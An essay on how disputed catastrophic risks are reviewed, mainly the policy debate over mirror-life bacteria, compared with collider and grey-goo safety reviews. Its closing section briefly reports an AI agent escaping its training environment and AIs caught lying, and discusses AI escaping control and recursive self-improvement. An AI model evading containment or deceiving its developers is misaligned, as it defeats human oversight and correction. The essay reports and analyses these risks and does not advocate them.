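Most of the 38 had been sceptical at the start. They described their analysis as "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability of disaster. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah and one of the authors, said that they didn't have enough information for a definitive estimate, as IFLScience reported. Their confidence varied a good deal from one claim to another:

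| Claim | The authors' wording |
|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria could grow outside a laboratory | "plausible" |
| They would evade many immune defences | "likely" |
| They would escape viruses and many other predators | "likely" |
| They would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species | "cannot rule out" |
| Countermeasures would be enough to stop their spread | "very unlikely" |

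The paper uses its weakest wording, "cannot rule out", for the worst outcome. That phrase claims little by itself, since a physicist told *The Sunday Times* in 1999 that he couldn't prove the Brookhaven collider safe. It carries more weight here because the paper describes several of the steps leading to the disaster as likely, whereas in the strangelet case physicists had good reasons to doubt that the first three steps could happen.

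The evidence for those steps is still indirect. The authors predicted what a whole mirror organism would do from what biologists know about individual mirror molecules and ordinary immune systems. Some of what remains unknown could turn out to be reassuring. AAI notes that a few immune defences depend less on handedness, and that nobody knows whether the white blood cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill mirror ones. An immune system that was badly impaired but still partly working might cope with many infections. The authors proposed studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and invited evidence and arguments they had not considered.

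### No mirror life without evidence of safety

Adamala and colleagues argued that no one should create mirror life, even with built-in safeguards, unless there was compelling evidence that it would not pose extraordinary danger. They wanted funders not to support research aimed at creating it and governments not to permit such research. They also wanted oversight of some of the technologies that would make mirror life easier to create. They proposed no new restrictions on work on mirror molecules as medicines or on most synthetic-cell research.

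Under this rule, the burden of proof falls on those who want to make mirror life, before any of them can. The warning based this request on a detailed chain of events that other scientists could check, not on mere suspicion. Germany's Constitutional Court had demanded roughly the same of the LHC's critics.

One reason to act so early is that a mistake might be permanent. Kay told the University of Utah that it would be extremely hard "to try to put that genie back in the bottle". Researchers usually study dangerous microbes in secure laboratories, but laboratories have accidents. The authors also argued that if someone made a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium, other people could copy the work and leave out the safeguards. *Microbial Primer* (2026), co-written by Vaughn Cooper, another of the 38, still concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures are good enough to make the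 risk acceptable.

Another reason not to create mirror bacteria is that society would give up very little. Chemists can already make mirror-image drugs without them, and the Venter Institute could think of no use for the organisms that would offset the risks. This is the best reply to Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. The transistor had enormous benefits that nobody could have obtained in another way. Ellington also expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones, and worried that regulators would go further than the authors intended and hold back useful research. His concern about regulation is harder to answer, because the authors themselves wanted controls on some work that stops well short of a living cell.

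Adamala and her co-authors also did not specify what evidence would be compelling enough to satisfy the rule, or who would judge it. The most direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium and expose living things to it, which the rule forbids. Experiments on separate molecules could show that immune systems respond better than the authors feared, but they could hardly prove that a whole organism would be harmless in every ecosystem. The default might therefore last indefinitely. That seems reasonable while the benefits remain so small, but the default would need to be reconsidered if someone found an important use for mirror bacteria that chemistry could not provide.

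Institutions and critics have debated the recommendation since 2025, but nobody has tried to meet its standard. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

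## How institutions have assessed mirror life since 2025

The 38 people who wrote the 2024 warning asked others to look for evidence and arguments they had missed. Official bodies soon took up the subject. In January 2025 Todd Kuiken, an analyst who advises the US Congress, summarised it in the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The US National Academies held a workshop that September and published a record of it in 2026. The World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February 2026, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a short brief in March. In July, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) set out a plan in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute.

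These bodies had different jobs, so their conclusions don't all carry the same weight.

| Body | Job | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Inform Congress | Short review of the 2024 technical report and existing rules | Lists options and recommends none |
| National Academies | Host a discussion of the science, risks and governance | 26 presentations over two days | No agreed findings |
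| WHO | Explain the subject to governments and the public | Questions and answers, written with an expert advisory group | Mirror life could plausibly be catastrophic and has few benefits |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Brief the Secretary-General | Consultation with scientists | Countries should agree on limits well before mirror life is possible |
| Kalra and colleagues | Devise a strategy for the United States | Policy analysis that starts from the experts' warning | Prevent the first organism, in cooperation with China |

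Kuiken set out what Congress would gain and lose from a moratorium. It would give people time to discuss the research and design oversight for it, but it might hold back useful work, and scientists might move abroad if other countries didn't join in. He gave two precedents. In the 1970s biologists called for a pause in early genetic engineering, then let it continue under strict guidelines after a meeting at Asilomar in California. In 2012 researchers stopped some work on bird flu for 60 days. In both cases scientists paused experiments they already knew how to do. A moratorium on mirror life would start a decade or more before anyone could break it, so scientists would give up less, but it would be harder to say when it should end.

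He also asked whether Congress could use two existing American policies, one on research with dangerous germs and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both were already in doubt. A week earlier the White House had cancelled the executive order behind the screening policy and told agencies to consider delaying rules that had not yet taken effect. (Kuiken's account of the chemistry is muddled, since he describes mirror DNA as DNA assembled from left to right, but this doesn't affect his list of options.)

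### The National Academies workshop

The proceedings of the National Academies' 2025 workshop on mirror life record what individual speakers said, which neither the institution nor the other participants endorsed. The National Academies are best known for *consensus studies*, in which a committee of experts weighs the evidence and agrees on findings, which other experts then review. The workshop was not a consensus study, so its proceedings are not an official American finding on whether mirror life is dangerous.

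The organisers gave most of the first day to mirror molecules and their uses, and the second to health and ecology. One of the seven questions for discussion was which methods are suitable for assessing the risks, but the published list of main points doesn't include any. Karl Thompson, of Howard University, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views on mirror cells in nature varied. James Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' assessments.

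The speakers also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures that would reduce the risk. James Smith, of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence.

The UN board's brief is worded much more confidently, calling the risks of mirror molecules low and those of mirror life "extraordinarily high". The 2024 paper had said only that the worst outcome could not be ruled out, and nobody had seen a mirror organism since. The phrase is fair if the board meant that a great deal is at stake, but it goes beyond the evidence if the board meant that a catastrophe is very likely.

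### Many endorsements of one analysis

Probably fewer institutions have checked the biology of mirror life than have warned about it. WHO credited the 2024 group with the first in-depth assessment and cited no other. Kalra and colleagues treated the experts' warning as reason enough to start planning. Both approaches are sensible for a briefing or a strategy, but neither adds independent evidence that the warning is right.

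The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has also been involved in many of the discussions. Eleven of the 2024 authors sit on its advisory committee. It requested and funded the National Academies workshop, and two speakers in the closing session, Smith and Wagstaff, had links to it. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, a record of a grant for "scientist-led dialogues" on the threat, names Wagstaff. The Fund also provides the secretariat for an international group of experts, described in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The group's four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The group's task is to recommend ways to prevent mirror life, so it starts from the view that mirror life is "an unprecedented risk that demands action".

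Participants in a 2026 debate at WHO in Geneva raised the issue of funding. GESDA, the Geneva organisation that ran the event, reports in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) that government agencies in the United States, China and Europe paid for early mirror biology, while the recent warnings are associated with philanthropies and networks linked to *longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority.

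None of this shows the warning is wrong. The Fund paid for a workshop whose published record contains a lot of doubt about the danger, which is more than CERN or Brookhaven did for their critics. But if the 2024 analysis has a serious mistake, most of the later statements probably repeat it.

### What the scientists disagree about

People who call the alarm premature and people who want binding limits now largely agree on how soon anyone could make mirror life. The UN board expects it to take at least a decade. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. According to Kuiken, the technical report estimated that doing it within ten years would take money and effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion. That is more than seven times Drew Endy's estimate of the cost of an attempt, so these figures are not precise.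 At the National Academies workshop, co-chair Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism.

The two sides disagree about whether to restrict the research before mirror life is feasible. Kuiken reported that some researchers thought it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it. Waiting for such evidence makes sense for most technologies, because people can usually fix or withdraw something that turns out to be harmful. It works badly here if mirror bacteria would spread as the 2024 paper describes. Kalra and colleagues point out that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Whether it is safe to wait therefore depends on what the organism would do, which scientists dispute.

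Andrew Ellington told Scientific American in 2024 that he expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. Participants at the workshop listed many open questions, including how quickly immune systems would respond, whether mirror organisms could get enough food, and whether predators would eat them. Adams and another speaker, Lynn Rothschild, raised the problem of survivorship bias. Biologists' knowledge of life in the wild comes mostly from species that survived there, not the many that died out, so a new organism might find survival harder than the existing data suggest.

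There is much more agreement that nobody should create mirror life than about how dangerous it would be. A month after the workshop showed how far views on the danger varied, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) wrote of an "emerging scientific consensus" about the risks, and cited leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe who agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria. The benefits of mirror bacteria are so small that someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still decide that it isn't worth risking for a product that chemists can make in other ways. The agreement isn't complete, though. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) notes that some people see a self-copying mirror system as an attractive way to manufacture things, while others see it as a line that nobody should cross.

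Doubts about the danger of mirror life don't determine what the policy should be. Ellington has such doubts, but at the 2025 workshop he suggested that making a particular component, well short of a living cell, might be a red line because it might open a way to self-replication.

### How far to restrict work on mirror molecules

Participants in the debate distinguish mirror molecules from mirror life. The molecules may be useful as drugs and in diagnostic tests and sensors. Two speakers at the National Academies workshop said that mirror molecules offered significant benefits and few risks. WHO says the molecules are "not a focus of concern" but may not be entirely free of risk.

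A mirror organism would consist of mirror molecules, so better ways of making the molecules could eventually help someone make the organism. The UN board warned that continued progress could make the task cheaper and simpler and allow more people to attempt it. In September 2025, as the blog archive Rogue Scholar noted, *Nature* published a commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop and a news article about the growing argument over restrictions.

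Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that people who work on biosecurity tend to want wider limits, while those in medicine and biotechnology tend to worry about losing important new products. He thought it "completely uncontroversial" to ask scientists not to do research that would lead directly to mirror life. He was less sure about the intermediate component that Ellington had mentioned. He would prefer that nobody made it, but he could accept its use in manufacturing if the makers never put it into a cell.

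That compromise would protect useful research, but people who hadn't agreed to it could still use the published methods. At the Geneva debate, Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, argued for a few clear and narrow red lines rather than a broad framework meant to anticipate every danger. Narrow lines would be easier to agree on and would interfere less with medicine, but experts haven't agreed where to draw them.

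Society loses very little from a ban on making mirror bacteria, so the ban is reasonable even if the danger is quite unlikely. Banning earlier steps could deprive patients of new treatments, so the case for doing so depends much more on how the bacteria would behave. Critics of the 2024 paper still dispute its account of that behavior.

### Finding out without making one

The most direct test of the danger would be to make a mirror bacterium, which the 2024 authors want to forbid. *Risky Business*, from the American security organisation the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out that if the bacterium escaped, its makers would have no way of knowing whether it would persist and spread. Less direct experiments can raise a milder form of the same problem if they require researchers to develop new mirror components or methods. A test system that more closely resembled a whole organism would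 teach researchers more about the danger, but building it would also complete more of the work needed to make that organism.

Fady's centre has drawn up a list of questions that scientists could answer without advancing the technology, with grants to pay for the work. Ireland reports that the proposed experiments therefore carry a low risk of misuse. Fady most wants to know whether immune systems would really fail to detect mirror bacteria, and he thinks it "shouldn't be hard to check". He hopes the results will show whether the risk is as high as people thought.

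In November 2025 the centre published an early result, *Simulations suggest that antibiotics would not work on mirror bacterial targets*, by Fady and J. L. Ciccone. Ireland summarises the finding slightly less strongly than the title does, saying that few existing antibiotics would be effective. This agrees with WHO, which expects a small number to work because their molecules have no handedness or come as a mixture of both forms. The simulations are useful evidence about treatment, but they don't show that mirror bacteria could infect anyone.

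The evidence on immunity is less clear. Immune systems use sugars on the surface of cells to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and Ireland notes that the handedness of these sugars varies between species. Immune systems might therefore cope with unfamiliar forms better than the 2024 authors feared. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in small lab-grown tissues. They also asked what could be learned from insects and plants, though Ellington cautioned that insects lack the part of the immune system that learns to recognise new invaders.

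The US government is also paying for indirect evidence through the National Science Foundation's *Probing the Interactions of Mirror DNA with Cellular Machinery using Cell-Free Systems*, a project in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that uses parts of cells outside any living cell. The grant's description cites rising concern about mirror bacteria. In 2019 the foundation was funding scientists who hoped to build mirror cells.

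Each of these studies tests one step in the argument. Mirror bacteria could cause the feared infections only if they found food inside a host and escaped its defences, so strong evidence against either step would make the infections much less likely, but strong evidence for one would leave the other uncertain. Results from human cells would also be weak evidence about crops or ocean plankton, which have different defences. These experiments can still narrow the range of reasonable opinion, which another conference of the same experts is unlikely to do.

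### Voluntary promises and binding limits

Some groups have already recommended policies. Ireland writes that an international bioethics committee of UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium. People at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a milder appeal, which opposed creating mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Like the 2024 article, the appeal puts the burden of proof on those who want to create mirror life.

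Funders can act faster than governments. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation, published "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms" in November 2025. Ireland reports that several other American funders have ruled out such work or said that the synthetic biology they support should not enable it. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

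These decisions may be enough for now. Katarzyna Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community that had wanted to develop mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, but this does not mean they are actively working on one. However, a voluntary agreement among a few friendly laboratories weakens as the work becomes cheaper and more people can do it.

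Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists discussed mirror life in Paris in June 2025, and the hosts reported that many of them thought self-regulation was not enough. A second meeting followed in Manchester that September, on what Nautilus described as the "safety, ethics, and science diplomacy" of synthetic life. Sana Zakaria, of RAND Europe, told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be sufficient, but that they reacted very differently after her team took them through scenarios such as international tension leading a country to seek a new biological weapon. However, a vivid scenario can persuade people regardless of how likely the event is.

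Governments have done little so far. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that none had yet set out a policy response. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups working on catastrophic biological risks, reports that Britain has committed to work on identifying and reducing the danger, which is a promise to develop a policy. The newsletter also describes a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms "should never be created". Neither organisation is a government, but the statement suggests that American and Chinese experts can agree on this.

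Parker and colleagues also advised governments to talk about mirror life openly and clearly, adapt the message to the audience, prepare for objections, and be careful with analogies. The advice about analogies seems especially good after Brookhaven, where Frank Wilczek's comparison with ice-nine helped spread the fear he was trying to calm.

#### Can anyone wait for warning signs?

At the Geneva debate, Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind supported "adaptive governance", meaning rules that change as a technology develops. Kalra and her co-authors think this would do little to protect against mirror life, because it has few reliable early warning signs. Zakaria, their colleague in Europe, wants people to agree on which signs to look for and who is responsible for watching for them. Smith's proposal for stopping points also depends on researchers recognising a dangerous advance before it is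 too late.

These positions can be reconciled. Stopping points could work for laboratories that publish what they do, since others would see them getting close to one, but they wouldn't reveal a secret programme. Kalra and colleagues list three reasons why someone might start one: they don't believe the warnings, they think they can control the risk, or they expect mirror life to be a controllable weapon. The organism could spread worldwide whichever country made it, so keeping the technology among allies would not protect anyone.

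They therefore want the United States to work with China on shared risk assessments and monitoring, and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. Such a promise, which would be hard to defend in an ordinary arms race, makes sense if mirror bacteria would endanger their makers as much as anyone else, because a country would gain no protection by making its own.

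Someone at the Geneva debate asked how the rest of the world could hold the rule-makers to account if only a dozen countries could afford the research. Escher and Adam Day, of the United Nations University, pointed to CERN and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. They thought both had lasted because many countries benefited from them. The ozone treaty is only partly reassuring, because it dealt with chemicals and damage that scientists could measure, and mirror life has not yet produced anything they can measure.

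The Fund and the Carnegie Endowment organised the next large meeting, in Singapore in September 2026. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* described it as the leading near-term chance to build support for prohibiting the component that Ellington and Fady had discussed. Founders Pledge hoped for an agreement before AI sped up synthetic biology enough to make the component feasible. The Pandora Report (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, carried a notice of the conference on 25 September.

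## How the reviews compare

The table compares the reviews of the five hazards. Only the mirror-life scientists wrote down who should have to prove what, so the other entries in that column describe what happened in practice.

| Hazard | What was in doubt | Who asked | Who answered, and their stake | Kind of evidence | Figure given | Who had to prove what | How public | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
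| Atmospheric ignition | Whether burning air could gain heat faster than it lost it | Teller, inside the bomb project | Bethe, then Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, all from the bomb project | Theory with pessimistic assumptions; few measurements | Safety factor of at least 1.6; no probability | Objectors had to prove danger, if Pearl Buck's account is right | Secret until the 1970s | Bomb test in July 1945, before the main report |
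| Strangelets | Whether dangerous ones exist and a collider could make them | Brookhaven's director, after letters in a magazine | Four physicists who, Posner said, wanted the collider's results; separately, three CERN theorists | Theory; survival of the Moon and stars | Upper limits, mostly from 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> over ten years | No stated rule; the laboratory judged its own case | Published reports and wide press coverage | Collider started in 2000 |
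| Black holes | Whether the LHC could make them and whether they would evaporate | CERN's management | Five physicists, four of them at CERN; then a panel advising CERN | Theory; survival of dense stars | None | CERN had to satisfy its own advisers; critics in Germany's highest court had to describe a coherent danger | Published about three months before the first beam | Collider started in 2008 |
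| Grey goo | Whether anyone could build free-living replicators, and whether they would spread | The British government and the US Congress | Panels from the national academies, which were not building replicators | Judgements about engineering | None | Supporters of molecular manufacturing had to show it was feasible | Published reports | Research continued, with more attention to nanoparticles |
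| Mirror life | How far it would escape immune systems and predators, and how much harm it would do | A charitable funder and the biologists it consulted | 38 scientists, some giving up their own goal; the funder was looking for catastrophic risks | Inference from mirror molecules and ordinary organisms | None | Builders must show it would not be extraordinarily dangerous | Published at least a decade before anyone could build it | Several funders refuse support; no government policy by July 2026 |

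### What the reviewers could appeal to

The physicists could apply tested theories and, for the colliders, point to cosmic rays, while the reviews of grey goo and mirror life had no natural examples to draw on. Biologists therefore can't get the kind of reassurance that the survival of old white dwarfs gave physicists, though the lack of natural examples isn't evidence that grey goo or mirror life would be dangerous.

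A second kind of evidence helps, but it's easy to exaggerate how much. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2001) reports that an eminent colleague wanted to multiply the small theoretical probabilities of a strangelet disaster by the small upper limit from cosmic rays, which would give a much smaller number. Calogero replied with the example of a box containing one black ball and one white ball. Theory and a long record of past draws both give a half as the chance of drawing the black ball. Multiplying the two would give a quarter, but the chance is still a half. The record gives more reason to trust the theoretical estimate but doesn't lower it.

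Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a risk model predicts smaller, more common accidents, and comparing those predictions with what has happened. This would work for a chemical plant but is much harder for these five hazards, because none has a record of minor accidents. For mirror life, the nearest substitute is to test individual steps of the argument.

### When the reviews came

The main reports on the three physics hazards came either shortly before the decision or after it. Calogero thought Brookhaven had commissioned its review "perhaps a bit late in the game". He wanted laboratories to assess the risk before they had spent so much on an experiment that cancelling it would be very wasteful. He also said he would be "puzzled and disturbed" if the money spent on estimating the danger came to less than a few percent of the money spent on the apparatus. For a machine costing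 hundreds of millions of dollars, that means something like ten million dollars, probably far more than a report by four physicists cost. (He admitted that, as a theorist, he might be biased.)

A review done decades early avoids this problem but has less evidence to work with. Someone also has to repeat it as the technology changes, and nobody seems to have done that for grey goo.

An early review may also have to persuade many more people. CERN's management could decide by itself whether to switch on the LHC, but a decision by one laboratory not to make mirror life doesn't bind any other. Calogero explained why the number of people who can act matters so much. He would probably have accepted a one-in-a-trillion annual risk of global catastrophe from a major experiment. But suppose that each of the world's six billion people had the right to do something equally dangerous every year. The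 total annual risk would then be about

6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>-12</sup> = 0.006

or one catastrophe every 170 years or so. He therefore wanted special attention to dangers that a few people could create on a small scale, and gave some experiments in molecular biology and genetic engineering as examples. Mirror life could join them as the work gets cheaper.

### What the reviewers wanted

Most of the physicists wanted to proceed, while some of the mirror-life scientists were giving up their own goal. Ord and his co-authors warn that wanting a particular answer can distort a reviewer's choice of model, whether the reviewer is an advocate or a protester. In the Brookhaven dispute, the physicists misread their own limits in a way that made the collider sound safer, and a slip by their critic Kent doubled the apparent risk. Bias would produce errors in these directions, but a handful of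 mistakes can't prove much.

Calogero noticed that some particle physicists told him to leave collider safety to the experts, or joked about it, but insisted that genetic engineering needed outside oversight because its dangers were real. A review is supposed to find out which dangers are real, so the physicists' own belief that colliders were safe was not a reason to skip one, even if they were right about genetic engineering.

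Reviewers also worried about how the public would react. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*, physicists after the war repeatedly ended secret debates about new accelerators by pointing to cosmic rays hitting the Moon. Kapusta recounts that the FBI put people who had written a 1993 magazine article about the Bevalac experiments on its Unabomber watch list because of the old disaster scenario.

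Calogero thought that fear of alarming people had made the Brookhaven reviewers and their defenders less candid. He also criticised *Nature* for rejecting the CERN theorists' paper on strangelets as not of sufficient general interest. Yet the open exchange between the Brookhaven reviewers and the CERN theorists had exposed weaknesses in both groups' limits.

### Who should have to prove what?

The precautionary rule in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* covers only serious or irreversible environmental damage and doesn't assign the burden of proof. A government could follow it and still let a collider run, as long as it took cheap precautions, such as raising the energy in steps. Under another principle, states should notify and consult other countries early about activities that may seriously harm the environment across borders. Calogero raised a similar issue about Brookhaven,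 where American institutions would decide and most of the people supposedly at risk had no say.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. It puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also calls for an open and democratic process that involves the people affected and considers every alternative, including doing nothing. The reviews of the bomb and the colliders fell well short of this standard. The mirror-life scientists also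 put the burden of proof on proponents, but only for one kind of organism and an extreme harm.

#### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. He points out that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. He thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the dangers. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

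The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point as a joke in *Better safe than sorry*. He demanded that the LHC start at once and keep running until someone proved it was safe to turn off. Otherwise, aliens might arrive, discover that humans had not yet found the Higgs boson, and enslave them for being so primitive. Kent takes a more plausible version seriously. Basic research might one day lead to a discovery that saves a huge number of lives. The chance that any one experiment does so may be tiny, but it isn't necessarily small compared with the risks he wanted laboratories to exclude.

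The strength of Sunstein's objection depends on the downsides of a ban. It is strong against the proposed moratorium on all nanotechnology, and it was a serious problem in 1942, when abandoning the bomb might have left Germany to build one first. It has little force against a ban on mirror bacteria, because the downsides of that ban would be very small.

Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, defends the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He says that shifting the burden of proof makes clear to firms that they must research the dangers of what they do. This is a good reason to put the burden on a company that can test a new chemical before selling it, but it is less helpful for replicators and mirror life, where the only decisive test is to create the hazard.

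#### A narrower principle for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes taking precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the outcome. Johnson would concentrate on a smaller group of catastrophic hazards, in which a tiny trigger, such as a single collision between nuclei, releases an enormous force. This group excludes climate change, which whole societies cause over decades.

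Sunstein's narrower principle is hard to apply to the hazards in the table because of the word "possible". The principle applies once governments accept that a catastrophe could happen, but for strangelets and black holes, that was the main thing in dispute. *Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has the same problem. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes a widely held view that this approach may be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm" and its effects are uncertain. Someone still has to decide whether the risk is nontrivial, so neither rule can replace a review of the science.

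#### Posner's alternative

Richard Posner's cost-benefit figures for Brookhaven's collider imply a limit on the acceptable risk. With a net benefit of $400 million, and a cost of $500 trillion for human extinction, the collider was worth running if the chance of disaster over ten years was below

$400 million ÷ $500 trillion = 8 × 10<sup>-7</sup>

Posner assumed a chance of one in a million, which is slightly too high to pass. A risk as high as the supernova limit of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> would have passed easily.

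The main strength of cost-benefit analysis is that it shows what the decision depends on. One factor is the chance that the safety argument is wrong. In Ord and his co-authors' example, allowing for a flaw brings the risk to just over one in a million, which would change Posner's answer from yes to no. Another is the value of future people. Counting the 10<sup>17</sup> future lives in Kent's rough calculation at the same $50,000 each lowers the highest acceptable risk from 8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to about 8 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't establish which numbers are right, but it lets readers see which ones to argue about, which is harder with a phrase like "no conceivable threat".

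### Proposed remedies

Calogero proposed that a *blue team* try to assess the danger objectively while a *red team* made a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous. The blue team would then answer the red team, and the decision-makers could follow the debate. He considered the existing strangelet papers to be the work of blue teams.

The reviewers had looked at whether a strangelet would destroy the whole planet. He suggested that a red team might have asked whether it could instead grow to a certain size and break up, causing a nuclear explosion near the laboratory, though he admitted that this would take some contrived physics.

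A review with two teams needs more time and more experts. The red team can also make almost anything look dangerous by choosing far-fetched assumptions or stretching the meaning of "dangerous", although Calogero expected the blue team to point this out. As he understood it, nuclear power plants are already licensed in more or less this way. The planners organise the blue team, and the authorities that approve construction organise the red one. Neither Brookhaven nor CERN appointed a red team for the reviews in the table. The mirror-life group did something similar, but its devil's advocates had to argue for safety.

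Ord and colleagues think independent replication is the most effective way to remove many errors. They cite five prominent papers on protein structure that researchers had to retract because a data-processing mistake had reversed the handedness of the molecules. Repeating a calculation costs far less than building a collider, but it takes skilled people away from their own research, and it may miss mistakes that both teams share. For instance, a search routine in the standard libraries of the Java programming language contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years, and two teams relying on it could have reached the same wrong answer.

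Physicists have rechecked some of these arguments. Weaver and Wood re-examined atmospheric ignition in 1979, and Sokolov and Pshirkov found a simplification in the LHC's black-hole calculations in 2016. Both checks came years after the decisions they might have affected. No institution in the five cases required independent replication before going ahead.

Kent and Calogero both wanted experts with no stake in the experiment. But Calogero acknowledged that the people who know most about an experiment are often the keenest to see its results. Outsiders may need a long time to learn the subject. Governments used outside panels for nanotechnology, but the American one never answered Congress's question about replicators, so independence doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Courts could also provide an outside check, but MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole*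 (2010) attributes the failure of the collider suits to jurisdictional problems rather than the science.

An independent body also needs protection from the government that created it. Calogero describes a French committee on major risks, set up under President Mitterrand, that could choose its own topics and publish without permission. Among other things, it examined a plan to run a high-speed railway line close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterwards, the government abolished the committee with a single line in a budget bill and gave no explanation. Calogero suspected the railway was the reason.

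The last proposal is to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the result. Britain's radiation authority did this for nuclear waste, setting a ceiling of one in 100,000 a year as well as its target of one in a million. No laboratory in the five cases had an equivalent rule for the risk of destroying the world.

Agreeing on a risk threshold would be difficult. Calogero began with the natural risk of a large asteroid impact, about one in 100 million a year, and suggested that an artificial risk should be up to 10,000 times smaller. His resulting limit of one in a trillion is a thousand times looser than Kent's. Kent doubted that people would ever settle on a single number, and accepted that a strict limit might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. Applying a threshold also requires an estimate of the probability, which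 the reviewers didn't provide for four of the five hazards.

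## How disputed catastrophic risks from AI are reviewed

Several AI companies have published *frontier safety frameworks*, rules that specify which capabilities or risks trigger which extra safeguards. Most of the triggers are capabilities, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

People disagree about whether three things could happen:

1. AI systems escape human control and do enormous damage.
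2. AI helps people cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon.
3. AI takes over AI research and improves itself until it becomes a *superintelligence*, far more capable than humans at almost everything.

AI systems have already escaped in small ways. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by itself, got out of its closed training environment (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). It is still uncertain whether an AI system could stay out of control once people tried to stop it, and how much harm it would do.

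Nobody doubts that weapons can cause catastrophic harm, since governments built biological weapons long before modern AI. The dispute is over whether an AI model's help would let someone succeed who would otherwise have failed.

The third possibility depends on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up again. AI already helps with this research, but nobody knows whether the process would keep accelerating or be limited by something AI can't speed up.

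### Who believes what

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is among the most alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that progress this fast would probably kill everyone. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview that Prospect quotes that researchers were catching AIs in what looked like blatant lies. Such lies are good evidence that developers don't fully control what their training produces, but much weaker evidence that an AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

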